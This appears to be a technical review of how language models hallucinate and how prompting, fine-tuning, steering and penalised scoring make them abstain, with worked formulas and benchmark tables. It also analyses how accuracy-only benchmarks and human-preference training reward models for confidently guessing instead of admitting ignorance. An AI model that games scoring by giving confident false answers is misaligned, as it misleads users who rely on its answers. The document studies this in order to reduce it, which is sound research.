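# Steering versus abstention training for questions a language model cannot answer

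## What it means for a model not to know an answer

A large language model is a program that continues text one piece at a time, choosing each piece from probabilities it learned from a very large body of writing. It answers questions the same way, and nothing in this procedure stops it when it has not learned the fact. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, an open model with about 600 billion parameters, for the birthday of the paper's first author, Adam Tauman Kalai. They requested a day and month only if the model knew. On three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but his birthday is in autumn.

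Plausible falsehoods like this are called hallucinations. An abstention is a response, such as "I don't know," that gives no substantive answer and says that the model does not know or cannot tell. Abstaining here would not have deprived the user of a correct answer, because the model had none to give. A model that abstained on every question about people would also avoid giving false birthdays, but it would be of little use. Abstention is useful when the model would otherwise answer incorrectly, so we first need to identify those questions.

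Birthdays are a clean example because they follow no pattern. A model that has never read a person's birthday cannot work it out from anything else. Kalai and colleagues turn this into a bound on the errors of a base model, meaning a model fresh from pretraining, the stage at which it learns from raw text. They treat the model as a classifier that sorts plausible statements into valid ones and errors, test it on an even mix of the two, and show that

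$$\text{error rate} \;\ge\; 2 \cdot \text{misclassification rate} \;-\; \frac{|V|}{|E|} \;-\; \delta .$$

Here $|V|$ and $|E|$ count the valid statements and the plausible errors, and $\delta$ measures how badly calibrated the model's probabilities are. A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the fraction is tiny, and Kalai and colleagues argue that $\delta$ is small after pretraining. A model that cannot tell true dates from false ones must therefore produce false ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the expected rate of false birthdays is at least 20%. A finished product can still avoid hallucination, because a model that always replies "I don't know" makes no errors.

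A model can also answer more questions correctly than another and still guess more often when it lacks the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests models, found in November 2025 that Grok 4 gave the largest share of correct answers on its AA-Omniscience test. Claude 4.5 Haiku guessed on 28% of the questions it lacked the knowledge to answer, which was the lowest rate and less than a third of that for GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro.

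### Unlearned facts, invented names and other reasons to decline

A model should decline some questions for reasons other than ignorance. In *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026) wrote pairs of requests that differ only in the part that should prevent an answer. "When did the film *Casino Royale* come out?" is ambiguous because more than one film has that title, and adding the year 2006 removes the ambiguity. "Who wrote the novel *Starlight Reverie*?" asks about a book that does not exist, whereas the same question about *Pride and Prejudice* has an answer. Another pair matches a harmful request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock with a harmless request for one on planning the week's meals.

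Kalai's birthday is a real fact that a particular model has not learned, so it belongs in none of these groups. When a question is ambiguous, the model may know the release date of every *Casino Royale* and still need to ask which one the user means. When a request is harmful, the model may well have the answer but decline as a matter of policy (a safety refusal). *Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "knowledge refusal" for declining because information is missing. Of the cases here, only unlearned facts and invented entities involve missing information.

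Test builders often use invented entities because questions about them need no answer key. *HalluLens* (2025) mixes parts of real names into new ones and asks for information about, for example, the animal "Penapis lusitanica". No such animal exists, so any information about it in the reply counts as a hallucination. UnknownBench, a collection that *Stick to What You Know* (2026) describes and uses, has three kinds of unanswerable question. Some rest on a false premise about how things are related, some ask about a concept with a made-up name, and some are ordinary questions in which a non-existent concept replaces a noun. Each set also contains answerable questions, without which a model that declined everything would get full marks. Of the training methods in the same paper, Recall Rewrite refused the most unanswerable questions but also had the lowest precision, meaning that a larger share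 of its refusals were on answerable questions.

A good score on invented entities may not carry over to unlearned facts. An invented name can be detectable just because it is unfamiliar, whereas a model may recognise Kalai's name, which appears on many papers, without knowing his birthday. A detector of unfamiliar names would therefore catch "Penapis lusitanica" and miss the birthday. Invented entities may also have appeared in a model's training text. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2025) separates synthetic claims, which no model has seen before, from claims about fictional cities in novels, films and games, many of which have probably appeared in training text. A model asked about one of those cities may have plenty to recall.

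An abstention rate also depends on what the test counts as abstaining. The classifier in *PhantomBench* (2026), a test built on invented terms and entities, accepts five kinds of reply as abstention. One is a plain statement that the model does not know the term. Another treats the term as real but avoids answering the question, which would hardly count as abstention under the definition above. Abstention rates from two such tests cannot be compared without reading both sets of instructions.

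### Deciding which facts a model knows

An invented entity is meant to be unknown to every model, but a real fact may be known to one model and unknown to another. Researchers cannot look this up in the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so they ask the model and compare its replies with an answer key. They can generate replies by greedy decoding, which takes the most probable continuation at every step and gives the same reply each time, or by sampling, which draws continuations at random according to their probabilities and can give a different reply on every run.

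The rule that takes the least compute uses a single reply. *R-Tuning* (Zhang, Diao and colleagues, 2023), which introduced refusal-aware instruction tuning, ran the model once on each training question. Questions where the reply matched the answer key went into the "certain" set, and the rest went into the "uncertain" set. This labels every question, including those the model gets right about half the time.

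Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination reduction with CASAL*, sample ten replies per question. They label a question known if at least seven replies are correct and unknown if at least seven are wrong, and they leave it unlabelled if four to six are correct. The label depends partly on chance. If the model has a 50% chance of answering a question correctly, the question has about a 66% chance of going unlabelled, a 17% chance of being labelled known, and a 17% chance of being labelled unknown.

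Ferrando and colleagues label entities rather than questions. They took basketball players, films, cities and songs from the Wikidata database and prompted the model for several attributes of each. They call an entity known if the model gets at least two attributes right and unknown if it gets all of them wrong, and they discard the rest. They acknowledge that this mislabels some entities, since a model can guess an attribute of an entity it doesn't know, or fail on the attributes tested while knowing others.

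Suppose someone asks a model who directed a little-known film. In ten samples, it names the right director three times and seven different wrong directors once each. The right name is the most likely reply, so a greedy answer would be correct and the question would count as known under the R-Tuning rule. Under the CASAL rule, the seven wrong replies make it unknown. Under the rule of Ferrando and colleagues, the result also depends on the film's other attributes. If the model's one reply about the director is right and it also gets the release year right, the film is known. If the director is the only attribute it gets right, the film is dropped from the data. If it gets every attribute wrong, including the director, the film is unknown.

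When two sets of labels disagree about a question, fine-tuning on one would teach the model to decline it, while fine-tuning on the other would teach the model to answer it with confidence. A study that leaves out borderline questions compares only clear knowledge with clear ignorance, and any method will separate those two more easily than it separates the questions real users ask.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a rule that needs no answer key. They sampled ten replies and computed the entropy

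$$u = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j ,$$

where $p_j$ is the share of replies giving answer $j$. The half of the questions with the highest $u$ became the uncertain set. The film question has $u \approx 1.97$, close to the maximum of 2.30 for ten replies, and would probably land there. Now take a question to which the model gives the same wrong answer ten times. Its entropy is zero, the lowest possible value, and the rule would normally place it among the certain ones.

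### Uncertain and confident errors

That last case is common enough to need its own name. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (Sadeghi and Becker, 2026) tested three models with roughly 8 to 12 billion parameters on 4,000 questions from PopQA, a set of short factual questions about subjects of varying popularity. The prompt allowed "I don't know" as an answer and demonstrated it with a question about the father of an invented person, Zelvorin Takamashi. The models abstained on 57–78% of the questions and answered 11–21% correctly. To sort the remaining answers, Sadeghi and Becker compared each greedy answer with five sampled ones.

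If the greedy answer is wrong but at least one sample is right, they speak of a knowledge-available error: the model can reach the correct answer, at least sometimes. If none of the six answers is right, they look at how often the wrong greedy answer comes back. An uncertain error recurs in at most two of the five samples, a confident error in four or five. (Errors that recur exactly three times form a small class of their own.)

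| Questions out of 4,000 | LLaMA-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy answer correct | 845 | 472 | 644 |
| Wrong, but a sample is correct | 71 | 33 | 35 |
| Uncertain error | 180 | 123 | 328 |
| Confident error | 259 | 83 | 576 |

If the model produces the right answer with probability $p$ in each sample, all five samples miss it with probability $(1-p)^5$, which is 0.77 for $p = 0.05$ and 0.44 for $p = 0.15$. The second row is therefore an undercount, and more sampling would move some of the uncertain errors into it. As Sadeghi and Becker point out, the labels describe which answers the model can reach under this procedure. They do not establish whether the model knows the fact.

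Confident errors are hard to detect because the model gives the same wrong answer each time. The three false birthdays that DeepSeek-V3 gave were all different, so anyone who asked twice would have had reason to doubt them. If it had said 3 July every time, the repetition would have made the answer seem more reliable. Without an answer key, a confident error looks just like an answer the model knows, so a filter that withholds unstable answers lets it through. In Sadeghi and Becker's experiments, steering toward abstention also caught far fewer confident errors than uncertain ones. Confident errors outnumber uncertain ones in LLaMA and Gemma.

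*HACK* (Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues, 2025) sorts errors by whether the model has the correct fact and how certain it is of the wrong one. It concentrates on errors where the model answers correctly under a direct prompt but gives a wrong answer with high certainty when the question comes in a different setting. Several methods that reduced hallucination well on average did disproportionately badly on these errors. The confident errors in the table are not quite the same, because the model gave no correct answer in six tries. For those, Simhi and colleagues would suspect that the model memorised something false or made up something plausible. If it memorised a falsehood, it may have no internal sign of ignorance to find.

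### Activations, probes and steering

Such a sign, if it exists, would be inside the model. A model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers called a vector. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, attention blocks bring in information from other tokens, feed-forward blocks process the token by itself, and both add their output to the vector. This running sum is called the residual stream, and its value at one layer for one token is called an activation. Qwen3-4B, the small model that Itai and colleagues mainly study, has 36 layers, and each activation has 2,560 numbers. Researchers often read the activation at the last token of the question, when the model has processed the whole question but has not begun to answer.

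A direction is another vector of the same length, which one can picture as an arrow in the space of activations. The simplest way to get one for "unknown" is to average the activations on unknown questions and subtract the average on known questions, which gives the mean-difference direction. It has two uses. Multiplying an activation $h$ by the direction $d$, entry by entry, and summing gives a score, and a high score suggests an unknown question; a classifier that reads a property from activations in this way is a probe. Adding the direction while the model runs,

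$$h' = h + \alpha d ,$$

is steering. With a positive $\alpha$ it should make abstention more likely and with a negative one less likely, and the weights stay as they were. Reading and pushing are separate operations, and a direction that is good for one may be poor for the other.

An average includes every difference between the two groups of questions, relevant or not. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) divide activations more finely. An SAE is a separate network that learns to rebuild each activation as a weighted sum of a few directions out of many thousands. Each of these components is called a latent, and its weight, or strength, is zero on most inputs. Ferrando and colleagues found one latent that responds to names the model recognises, such as the Beatles song "Yellow Submarine", and another that responds to names it doesn't recognise, such as "Turquoise Submarine". Steering with a latent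 means adding its direction to the activation.

Steering cannot supply a fact the model lacks. Simhi and colleagues used this to check how they had labeled models' errors. When they steered models toward correct answers, errors made despite knowing the answer fell by as much as 22%, while errors made from not knowing it fell by less than 8%.

Unlike steering, training changes the model's weights. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer supplies example questions with target replies, and training raises the probability of each token in the target reply given the tokens before it. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a scoring rule gives each one a reward, and training makes the higher-reward answers more likely, so the developer doesn't need to supply target replies.

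None of the methods for making a model decline teaches it the missing fact; they exchange wrong answers for abstentions, and usually some right answers go too. There are five of them:

- An instruction in the prompt tells the model to answer only if it knows, as in the birthday question.
- Supervised fine-tuning gives it unknown questions with "I don't know", or an admission of doubt, as part of the target reply.
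- Reinforcement learning can reward an abstention less than a correct answer and more than a wrong one.
- A separate check lets the model answer, scores the confidence in that answer, and withholds it if the score is too low.
- Steering adds an "unknown" direction to the activations during the run, though Yang and colleagues train one layer to reproduce the effect so that nobody has to add it again.

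## How scoring treats guesses and abstentions

Whether a method gives up too many right answers to avoid errors depends on the values assigned to right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. Most tests of language models score both wrong answers and abstentions as zero.

### Right-or-wrong grading

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and anything else, including abstaining, earns 0. A model that has probability $p$ of being right earns $p$ on average by answering. Even a random guess at a birthday, which has a 1 in 365 chance of being right, scores higher on average than "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) prove in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that, whatever the model believes about the question, some answer has a higher expected score than abstaining. The list of plausible answers is finite and at least one of them must be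 correct, so at least one has a probability above zero.

They illustrate the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions.

| Share of all questions | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, although it gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were prompted to always make their best guess, GPT-5-mini answered slightly more questions correctly (21.8% against 20.2%). Its lower accuracy in the table therefore comes from declining more often, and there is no sign that it is less able to answer the questions correctly.

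### A penalty for wrong answers

Now let a wrong answer cost $L$ points, while a correct one still earns 1 and an abstention 0. Answering has the expected score

$$p - L(1-p),$$

which is above zero only if $p > L/(1+L)$. Call the right-hand side $t$. Solving for the penalty gives

$$L = \frac{t}{1-t},$$

so an examiner can decide how sure a model ought to be before it answers and set the penalty to match. For $t = 0.75$ the penalty is $0.75/0.25 = 3$. A model with an 80% chance of being right then expects $0.8 - 3 \times 0.2 = 0.2$ points from answering. With a 70% chance it expects $0.7 - 3 \times 0.3 = -0.2$ and does better to abstain. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.9 to a penalty of 9, and a threshold of 0 to ordinary right-or-wrong grading.

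The same rule appears in the literature on other scales. In their experiments, Kalai and colleagues give 1 for a correct answer, $t$ for an abstention and 0 for an error, because a model or a person can easily see what to do when abstaining earns, say, 75% credit. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) uses $1-t$, 0 and $-t$ for the same outcomes. Each scale is a stretched and shifted copy of the others, so the best decision is the same on all of them. The underlying idea is much older than language models, and Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, credits it to work by C. K. Chow in 1970.

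How large the penalty for a wrong answer should be depends on how the answer will be used. Making up the meaning of an acronym does less damage than making up the capacity limit of an elevator. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, but Kalai and colleagues point out that the guidelines attach no numbers to this ranking.

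A penalty for wrong answers gives a model a reason to abstain when its chance of being right is low, but the model still has to estimate that chance. A model that estimates an 80% chance on certain questions, but is right on only 60% of them, will answer them all under a penalty of 3 and average $0.6 - 3 \times 0.4 = -0.6$ points each. Something similar happened when Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA in February 2026. The prompt stated how the test would score abstentions, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four models scored below zero, which is worse than they would have done by declining every question.

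### Do benchmarks keep hallucination alive?

In their 2025 paper, Kalai and colleagues compared language models to students who guess on a hard exam, and blamed the guessing on how the exam is scored. They argue that developers choose training data, architectures and algorithms partly by benchmark scores. If the main benchmarks count only correct answers, a technique that replaces errors with abstentions will lower the scores whenever it also withholds a few correct answers, and will appear to make the model worse. They say adding more hallucination tests would not change this as long as the scores developers care about most still reward guessing, so they want to change how the main benchmarks are scored.

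The 2026 paper supports this with a survey and an experiment. The survey covers ten evaluations used in four influential leaderboards. Only WildBench, which has a language model grade replies to real user chats, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. Even there, guessing may score higher than abstaining, because the ten-point scale gives 3 or 4 to replies that don't help the user and 5 or 6 to fair replies that contain factual errors.

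For the experiment, Kalai and colleagues applied a simple remedy to the four models named above. Each model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and abstains if they don't.

| Model | Accuracy, without → with the remedy | Score with a penalty of 1, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 |
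| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The remedy looks harmful for all four models in the accuracy column and helpful for all four in the other. This shows that the incentive exists, but not that developers follow it. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini although it scored lower than the earlier o4-mini on SimpleQA accuracy, which is some evidence that they don't always. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that hallucination rates have fallen substantially since the early models, and most of that decline happened while accuracy was the headline figure. In OpenAI's plain-language summary of the work, they claim only that hallucinations persist "partly" because of evaluation methods.

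*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) identifies reinforcement learning from human feedback as another source of reward for confident guessing, besides benchmarks. In this method, people compare replies, a second model learns to predict their preferences, and the language model is then trained to produce replies that the second model scores highly. People often prefer a fluent, confident answer to a hedged one, so the language model can learn to sound sure. New scoring rules on leaderboards would not remove that pressure.

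One premise of the argument, Kalai and colleagues' observation that hallucination tests rarely appear on leaderboards, has weakened since 2025. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the nine evaluations in the company's headline Intelligence Index now include AA-Omniscience, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

Kalai and colleagues want benchmarks to state the scoring rule in each question, so that a model can guess when errors carry no penalty and abstain when the penalty is high. They concede that real users rarely state such a rule, and that sorting answers into correct, wrong and abstaining leaves out hedged answers such as "I would guess...". The four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but Moon found that small open models hardly reacted to the number in the prompt. The arithmetic behind penalising errors is sound, but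 nobody has yet measured how much hallucination would fall if leaderboards did so.

### Coverage and risk

A penalty turns correct answers, errors and abstentions into one number. For comparing methods it is often better to keep two. If a model answers a set $A$ out of $N$ questions, its coverage and risk are

$$c = \frac{|A|}{N}, \qquad r = \frac{\text{wrong answers in } A}{|A|}.$$

We can calculate coverage and risk from the table above. Without the remedy, Gemini 3 Pro had an accuracy of 0.71 and a score of 0.43 at a penalty of 1, so it answered about 28% of the questions wrongly. Its coverage was therefore about 99% and its risk about 28%. With the remedy, coverage fell to about 70% and risk to about 13%.

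When a separate confidence score decides which answers to release, coverage depends on the threshold. A strict threshold releases only the surest answers, and loosening it adds more answers, most of them more doubtful. Plotting the risk at each coverage gives the risk-coverage curve. A better method has a lower curve, and researchers sometimes summarise the curve by the area under it. A model that has learned to abstain by itself usually has no adjustable threshold, so it contributes a single point. Comparing it fairly with a method that has one means setting that threshold so that both answer the same share of questions, then comparing their risks.

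An example from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, shows why this is necessary. One model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right. Another answers 80% and gets 90% right. Out of 10,000 questions:

| | Cautious model | Talkative model |
|---|---|---|
| Answered | 500 | 8,000 |
| Correct | 495 | 7,200 |
| Wrong | 5 | 800 |
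| Correct, share of all questions | 4.95% | 72% |
| Wrong, share of all questions | 0.05% | 8% |

The cautious model makes fewer errors but also gives fewer correct answers than the talkative one, so their ranking depends on which we count. We can't tell from either count which model is better at choosing what to decline. If the talkative model answered only the 5% of questions it was surest about, it might also reach 99% accuracy.

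Any single score over all questions has to value an abstention somewhere between an error and a correct answer. Accuracy counts it as an error. The share of wrong answers treats it like a correct answer, so a model can lower that share by declining questions at random. Accuracy minus the share of wrong answers values an abstention halfway between the two. Accuracy on answered questions alone leaves abstentions out, so it doesn't penalize a model for seldom answering.

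The penalty rule makes the hidden value explicit, so we can see what depends on it. Per question, the cautious model scores $0.0495 - 0.0005L$ and the talkative one $0.72 - 0.08L$. The scores are equal at $L \approx 8.4$, which corresponds to a threshold of about 0.89. The talkative model is the better choice until the penalty exceeds that value, after which the cautious model is better. At $L = 9$ the talkative model scores exactly zero.

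An identity that Terven and colleagues give explains the zero. On the scale where an error costs $L$, it reads

$$\text{score} = \frac{c\,(1 - r - t)}{1-t}.$$

A model outscores one that abstains on every question only if its accuracy on the questions it answers, $1-r$, is above the threshold. A penalty of 9 gives a threshold of 0.9. The model that answers more often has an accuracy of 90%, so it scores the same as one that always abstains.

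### What "hallucination rate" can mean

The hallucination rate has different denominators in different papers and leaderboards. Kalai and colleagues, like Zhang, Wang and colleagues, use the plainest definition, which is the share of all questions that get a wrong answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* divides the number of wrong answers by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and abstentions. This rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one.

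Tests with invented names measure the share of questions that get any substantive answer. *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment* asked 57 models about 200 made-up species and allowed "NA" as a reply. The share ranged from 0.5% for gpt-5-nano to 92% for llama-3.2-3b-instruct. These figures include no real species, so a model could decline every question without penalty.

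The SimpleQA results from the start show how much the denominator matters:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong, share of all questions | 21% | 77% |
| Wrong, share of questions not answered correctly | 25% | 97% |
| Wrong, share of answered questions (risk) | 57% | 79% |

GPT-5-mini's reliability advantage over o4-mini is much smaller when measured by risk than it appears in the first two rows, because GPT-5-mini is wrong more often than right when it answers.

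A model can also have a low rate of the first two kinds because it answers very few questions. Artificial Analysis reported that, in an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience standings, a small model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest hallucination rate, 1%, while GPT-6 Astra had the highest net score.

Calibration error measures whether a model's stated confidence matches its actual accuracy. Some benchmark builders offer it as a sign of hallucination, but Kalai and colleagues point out that a model that always answers wrongly and always states 0% confidence has a calibration error of zero.

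### Splitting risk into answering and distinguishing

At matched coverage, one method can have lower risk than another because it answers better or because it is better at choosing which questions to decline. Zhang, Wang and colleagues separate the two by comparing the model's response to each question before and after the method is applied.

Start with a model that answers all $N$ questions. After training or filtering, some wrong answers have become right, some right answers have become wrong, and the model withholds others. The errors that remain are

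$$\text{errors after} = \text{errors before} - (\text{corrected} - \text{broken}) - \text{errors withheld}.$$

Dividing by the number of answered questions, $cN$, turns this into risk:

$$r(c) = \frac{r_0}{c} \;-\; G_{\text{ans}} \;-\; \frac{1-c}{c}\,G_{\text{dis}} .$$

Here $r_0$ is the starting model's risk when it answers everything. Answering ability, $G_{\text{ans}}$, is the number of corrected answers minus the number of broken ones, divided by the number of answered questions. Distinguishing ability, $G_{\text{dis}}$, is the share of abstentions that fall on questions the starting model got wrong. The factor in front of $G_{\text{dis}}$ converts it from a share of the $(1-c)N$ abstentions to a share of the $cN$ answers, which is how risk is measured.

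Suppose that 500 of 1,000 questions start out wrong, and that the model afterwards answers 600. It has corrected 40 errors, broken 10 right answers and withheld 320 errors. That leaves $500 - (40-10) - 320 = 150$ errors among 600 answers, a risk of 25%. In the formula:

$$r = \frac{0.5}{0.6} - \frac{30}{600} - \frac{0.4}{0.6}\cdot\frac{320}{400} = 0.833 - 0.050 - 0.533 = 0.25 .$$

The other 80 abstentions fell on questions that the model originally answered correctly, so they are over-abstention.

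A filter that leaves every answer unchanged has zero answering ability by construction. If it also withheld 320 errors among its 400 abstentions, 180 errors would remain and its risk would be 30%. To reach 25%, it would have to withhold 350 errors, which means raising its distinguishing ability from 80% to 87.5%. Even a perfect filter, with all 400 abstentions on wrong answers, would leave 100 errors and a risk of 16.7%, so reducing risk further at this coverage requires better answers.

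A gain of one percentage point in $G_{\text{dis}}$ lowers risk by two thirds of a point at 60% coverage, but by only a ninth of a point at 90% coverage. A method that answers most questions can therefore gain little from better abstention, and comparatively more from better answers. Zhang, Wang and colleagues use the split to argue that models trained to abstain outperform a good filter mostly because they answer better.

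The split grades every abstention by the *starting* model's answer, so an abstention counts as good even if the model has since learned the answer in training.

### Measuring whether refusals fall on the right questions

Comparing methods at matched coverage requires at least one of them to have an adjustable threshold. *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?* (Pan, Xu and colleagues, 2025) proposes a measure, the Refusal Index, that is meant to work for a model without one and to stay the same when a prompt merely makes the model more cautious. It measures "knowledge-aware refusal", where refusal means what this report calls abstention. The index is the rank correlation between the probability that the model refuses a question and the probability that it gets the question wrong. An index of 1 means that the model is always more likely to refuse whichever of two questions is harder for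 it, and an index of 0 means that its refusals are unrelated to difficulty.

The researchers can't observe either probability in a single run, so they estimate the correlation from two. In the first run, the model may refuse to answer. In the second, they ask it the refused questions again with a prompt that requires an answer. They then sort the questions into four groups by whether the model refused at first and whether its answer was wrong.

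To get from four counts to a correlation, Pan and colleagues imagine that every question has two hidden scores, one for the pull toward refusing and one for difficulty. Both follow a normal distribution, and their correlation is $\rho$. The model refuses when the first score passes a cut-off and errs when the second passes another. The overall refusal and error rates fix the cut-offs. Pan and colleagues then take the $\rho$ that makes the four counts most likely and convert it to a rank correlation with

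$$\rho_S = \frac{6}{\pi}\arcsin\frac{\rho}{2}.$$

If we treat the filter from the last example as a model's own refusals, the model refuses 400 of 1,000 questions and gets 320 of those wrong in the second run. It answers the other 600 and gets 180 wrong. This gives $\rho \approx 0.71$ and a Refusal Index of about 0.69. If it had refused 400 questions at random, it would have gotten about 200 of them wrong in the second run, and the index would have been near zero.

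Older measures change even when the only difference is how often a model refuses. SimpleQA's F-score is the harmonic mean of accuracy over all questions and accuracy over attempted questions. A model that is right half the time and never refuses has an F-score of 0.5. If it refuses 40% of questions at random, its F-score drops to 0.375, although in both cases it has no ability to choose which questions to refuse.

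Pan and colleagues checked the stability of their Refusal Index by running models on SimpleQA under four system prompts, from bold to cautious. Between the least and the most refusing run, the normalised F-score changed by an average of −0.54 across five models, and the index by +0.07. The index's average understates its movement a little, because increases and decreases partly cancelled. Ignoring the signs, the index changed by about 0.18 on average, a third of the F-score's change, though it changed by 0.42 for Gemma-3-12B. Across 16 models, model family predicted the index better than anything else, and larger models did not reliably score better.

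The index doesn't measure whether a model refuses often enough. A model could rank questions by difficulty very well and still answer nearly all of them, so anyone choosing a model for a risky task also needs to know its coverage and risk.

### Counting the abstentions

All these measures depend on sorting the replies into correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions. A program can identify abstentions by searching for set phrases such as "I don't know", or a second language model can judge whether each reply attempts an answer. A phrase search may count "I don't know for certain, but I believe it was 1987" as an abstention, while a model judge may count it as an answer. The two methods can also disagree on a reply that talks around the question without answering it, since it may contain none of the set phrases.

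Moon compared two scoring methods, a judge model and a fixed program, with labels from a blind reading of the replies. The program looked for an abstention phrase in the first sentence and matched answers against a list of accepted forms. On 240 randomly chosen replies, the judge matched 97.1% of the labels and the program matched 83.8%. On 60 further replies, chosen because the two methods gave different results, the judge matched 86.7% and the program 10%.

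Disagreements of this size can change a result. Two of Moon's seven hypothesis tests came out differently under the fixed program. For one model at a threshold of 0.75, two versions of the penalised score differed by 0.309 points per question, and 0.273 of that came from how abstentions were coded.

Kalai and colleagues note that judge models sometimes accept long wrong answers, even in mathematics, which further rewards answering over abstaining. Strict answer matching errs in the other direction by counting correct answers in unlisted forms as wrong, which inflates the measured risk.

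### Results in late 2026

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) is the most prominent current test of factual knowledge that penalises errors. Its 6,000 questions come from academic and industry sources and cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so it runs from −100 to 100. A wrong answer loses as much as a correct one gains (a penalty of 1) and an abstention scores 0, so answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above one half.

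Artificial Analysis reported that even the best models scored only slightly above zero when the test appeared in November 2025. Version 1.1, from October 2026, dropped questions that had become too easy. In Artificial Analysis's standings from about early November 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon ranked first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46.

The leading models reached their net scores in different ways. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, 68%, so its net score of 46 means that it answered about 22% of the questions wrongly. Gemini 4 Carbon had a hallucination rate of 11%, as Artificial Analysis defines it. Together with its net score, that implies about 59% correct and 5% wrong. With a penalty of 3 instead of 1, the same replies would give Carbon about 45 points and Fable 5.1 about 2, though a model that knew of the higher penalty might decline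 more often. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, 4%, but was not among the top three by net score, which together imply that it answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

A net score can also hide a change between two versions of one model. On the original version of the test, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 answered 67.2% of questions correctly, up from 65.4% for its predecessor, Fable 5. But it gave wrong answers to 72.6% of the questions it didn't get right, up from 63.6%. As a share of all questions, wrong answers were 23.8% for Fable 5.1 and 22.0% for Fable 5, so both models have a net score of about 43. With a penalty of 3 for each wrong answer, Fable 5 would have led by three to four points.

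## Telling the model to answer only when it is certain

The easiest way to get a model to abstain is to ask it to. An instruction adds only a few words to the prompt, doesn't require editing the weights or activations, and works even on models that users can reach only through a company's interface. Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and steering all take more work, so they are worth using only if they work better than a good instruction.

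Researchers use four main kinds of instruction, sometimes in combination:

- Permission to abstain. Moon uses the line "If you do not know the answer, say 'I don't know'."
- A confidence threshold. One wording, which Kalai and colleagues proposed, begins "Abstain if probability of being correct is < 75%" and adds that an abstention earns 75% of the credit for a correct answer.
- A point penalty. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, announce "+1 for a correct answer, −λ for an incorrect answer, and 0 for 'ABSTAIN'", with a number in place of λ.
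- Examples that include an abstention. Terven and colleagues state a threshold and then show the model two questions with their answers. One asks for the capital of France. The other is "What exact integer did an unspecified person privately choose yesterday?", and its answer is "IDK".

### Plain permission

The same instruction to admit uncertainty can affect models very differently. In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) asked three models questions from PopQA, first with no special instruction and then with an explicit request to reply "I don't know" when uncertain.

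| | Coverage, without → with permission | Risk, without → with permission |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 97% → 29% | 53% → 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% → 70% | 44% → 33% |
| Llama-3-8B | 96% → 0.2% | 68% → 12% |

Risk fell in all three models, but Llama-3-8B answered only about two in every thousand questions, so its 12% risk is based on very few answers. GPT-5 mini withheld more than half of all the correct answers it could give, as Zong and colleagues found when they made it guess at the questions it had declined.

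*Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification* (Hintsanen, 2026), a small study, reports much better results from an instruction. It used 50 hand-written items, most of which included a short text. Ten items had an answer in the text. The other forty called for abstention because the text lacked the answer, two sources disagreed, or the user demanded a confident reply without evidence. Hintsanen counted a hallucination mainly when a model answered an item it should have declined. An instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient cut the hallucination rate from 38% to 0% for GPT-4o-mini, from 30% to 0% for GPT-4o, and from 50% to 6% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o each declined one of the ten answerable items.

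These figures are weak evidence about how models handle facts they have to recall, because checking whether a supplied text contains an answer is a different task from judging whether one remembers a birthday. The mix of items also favours caution, because a model that abstained on everything would score 80% accuracy with no hallucinations. All three models are older OpenAI models, and Hintsanen acknowledges that the study never varied the wording of the instruction.

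### Following the threshold or reacting to the word "abstain"

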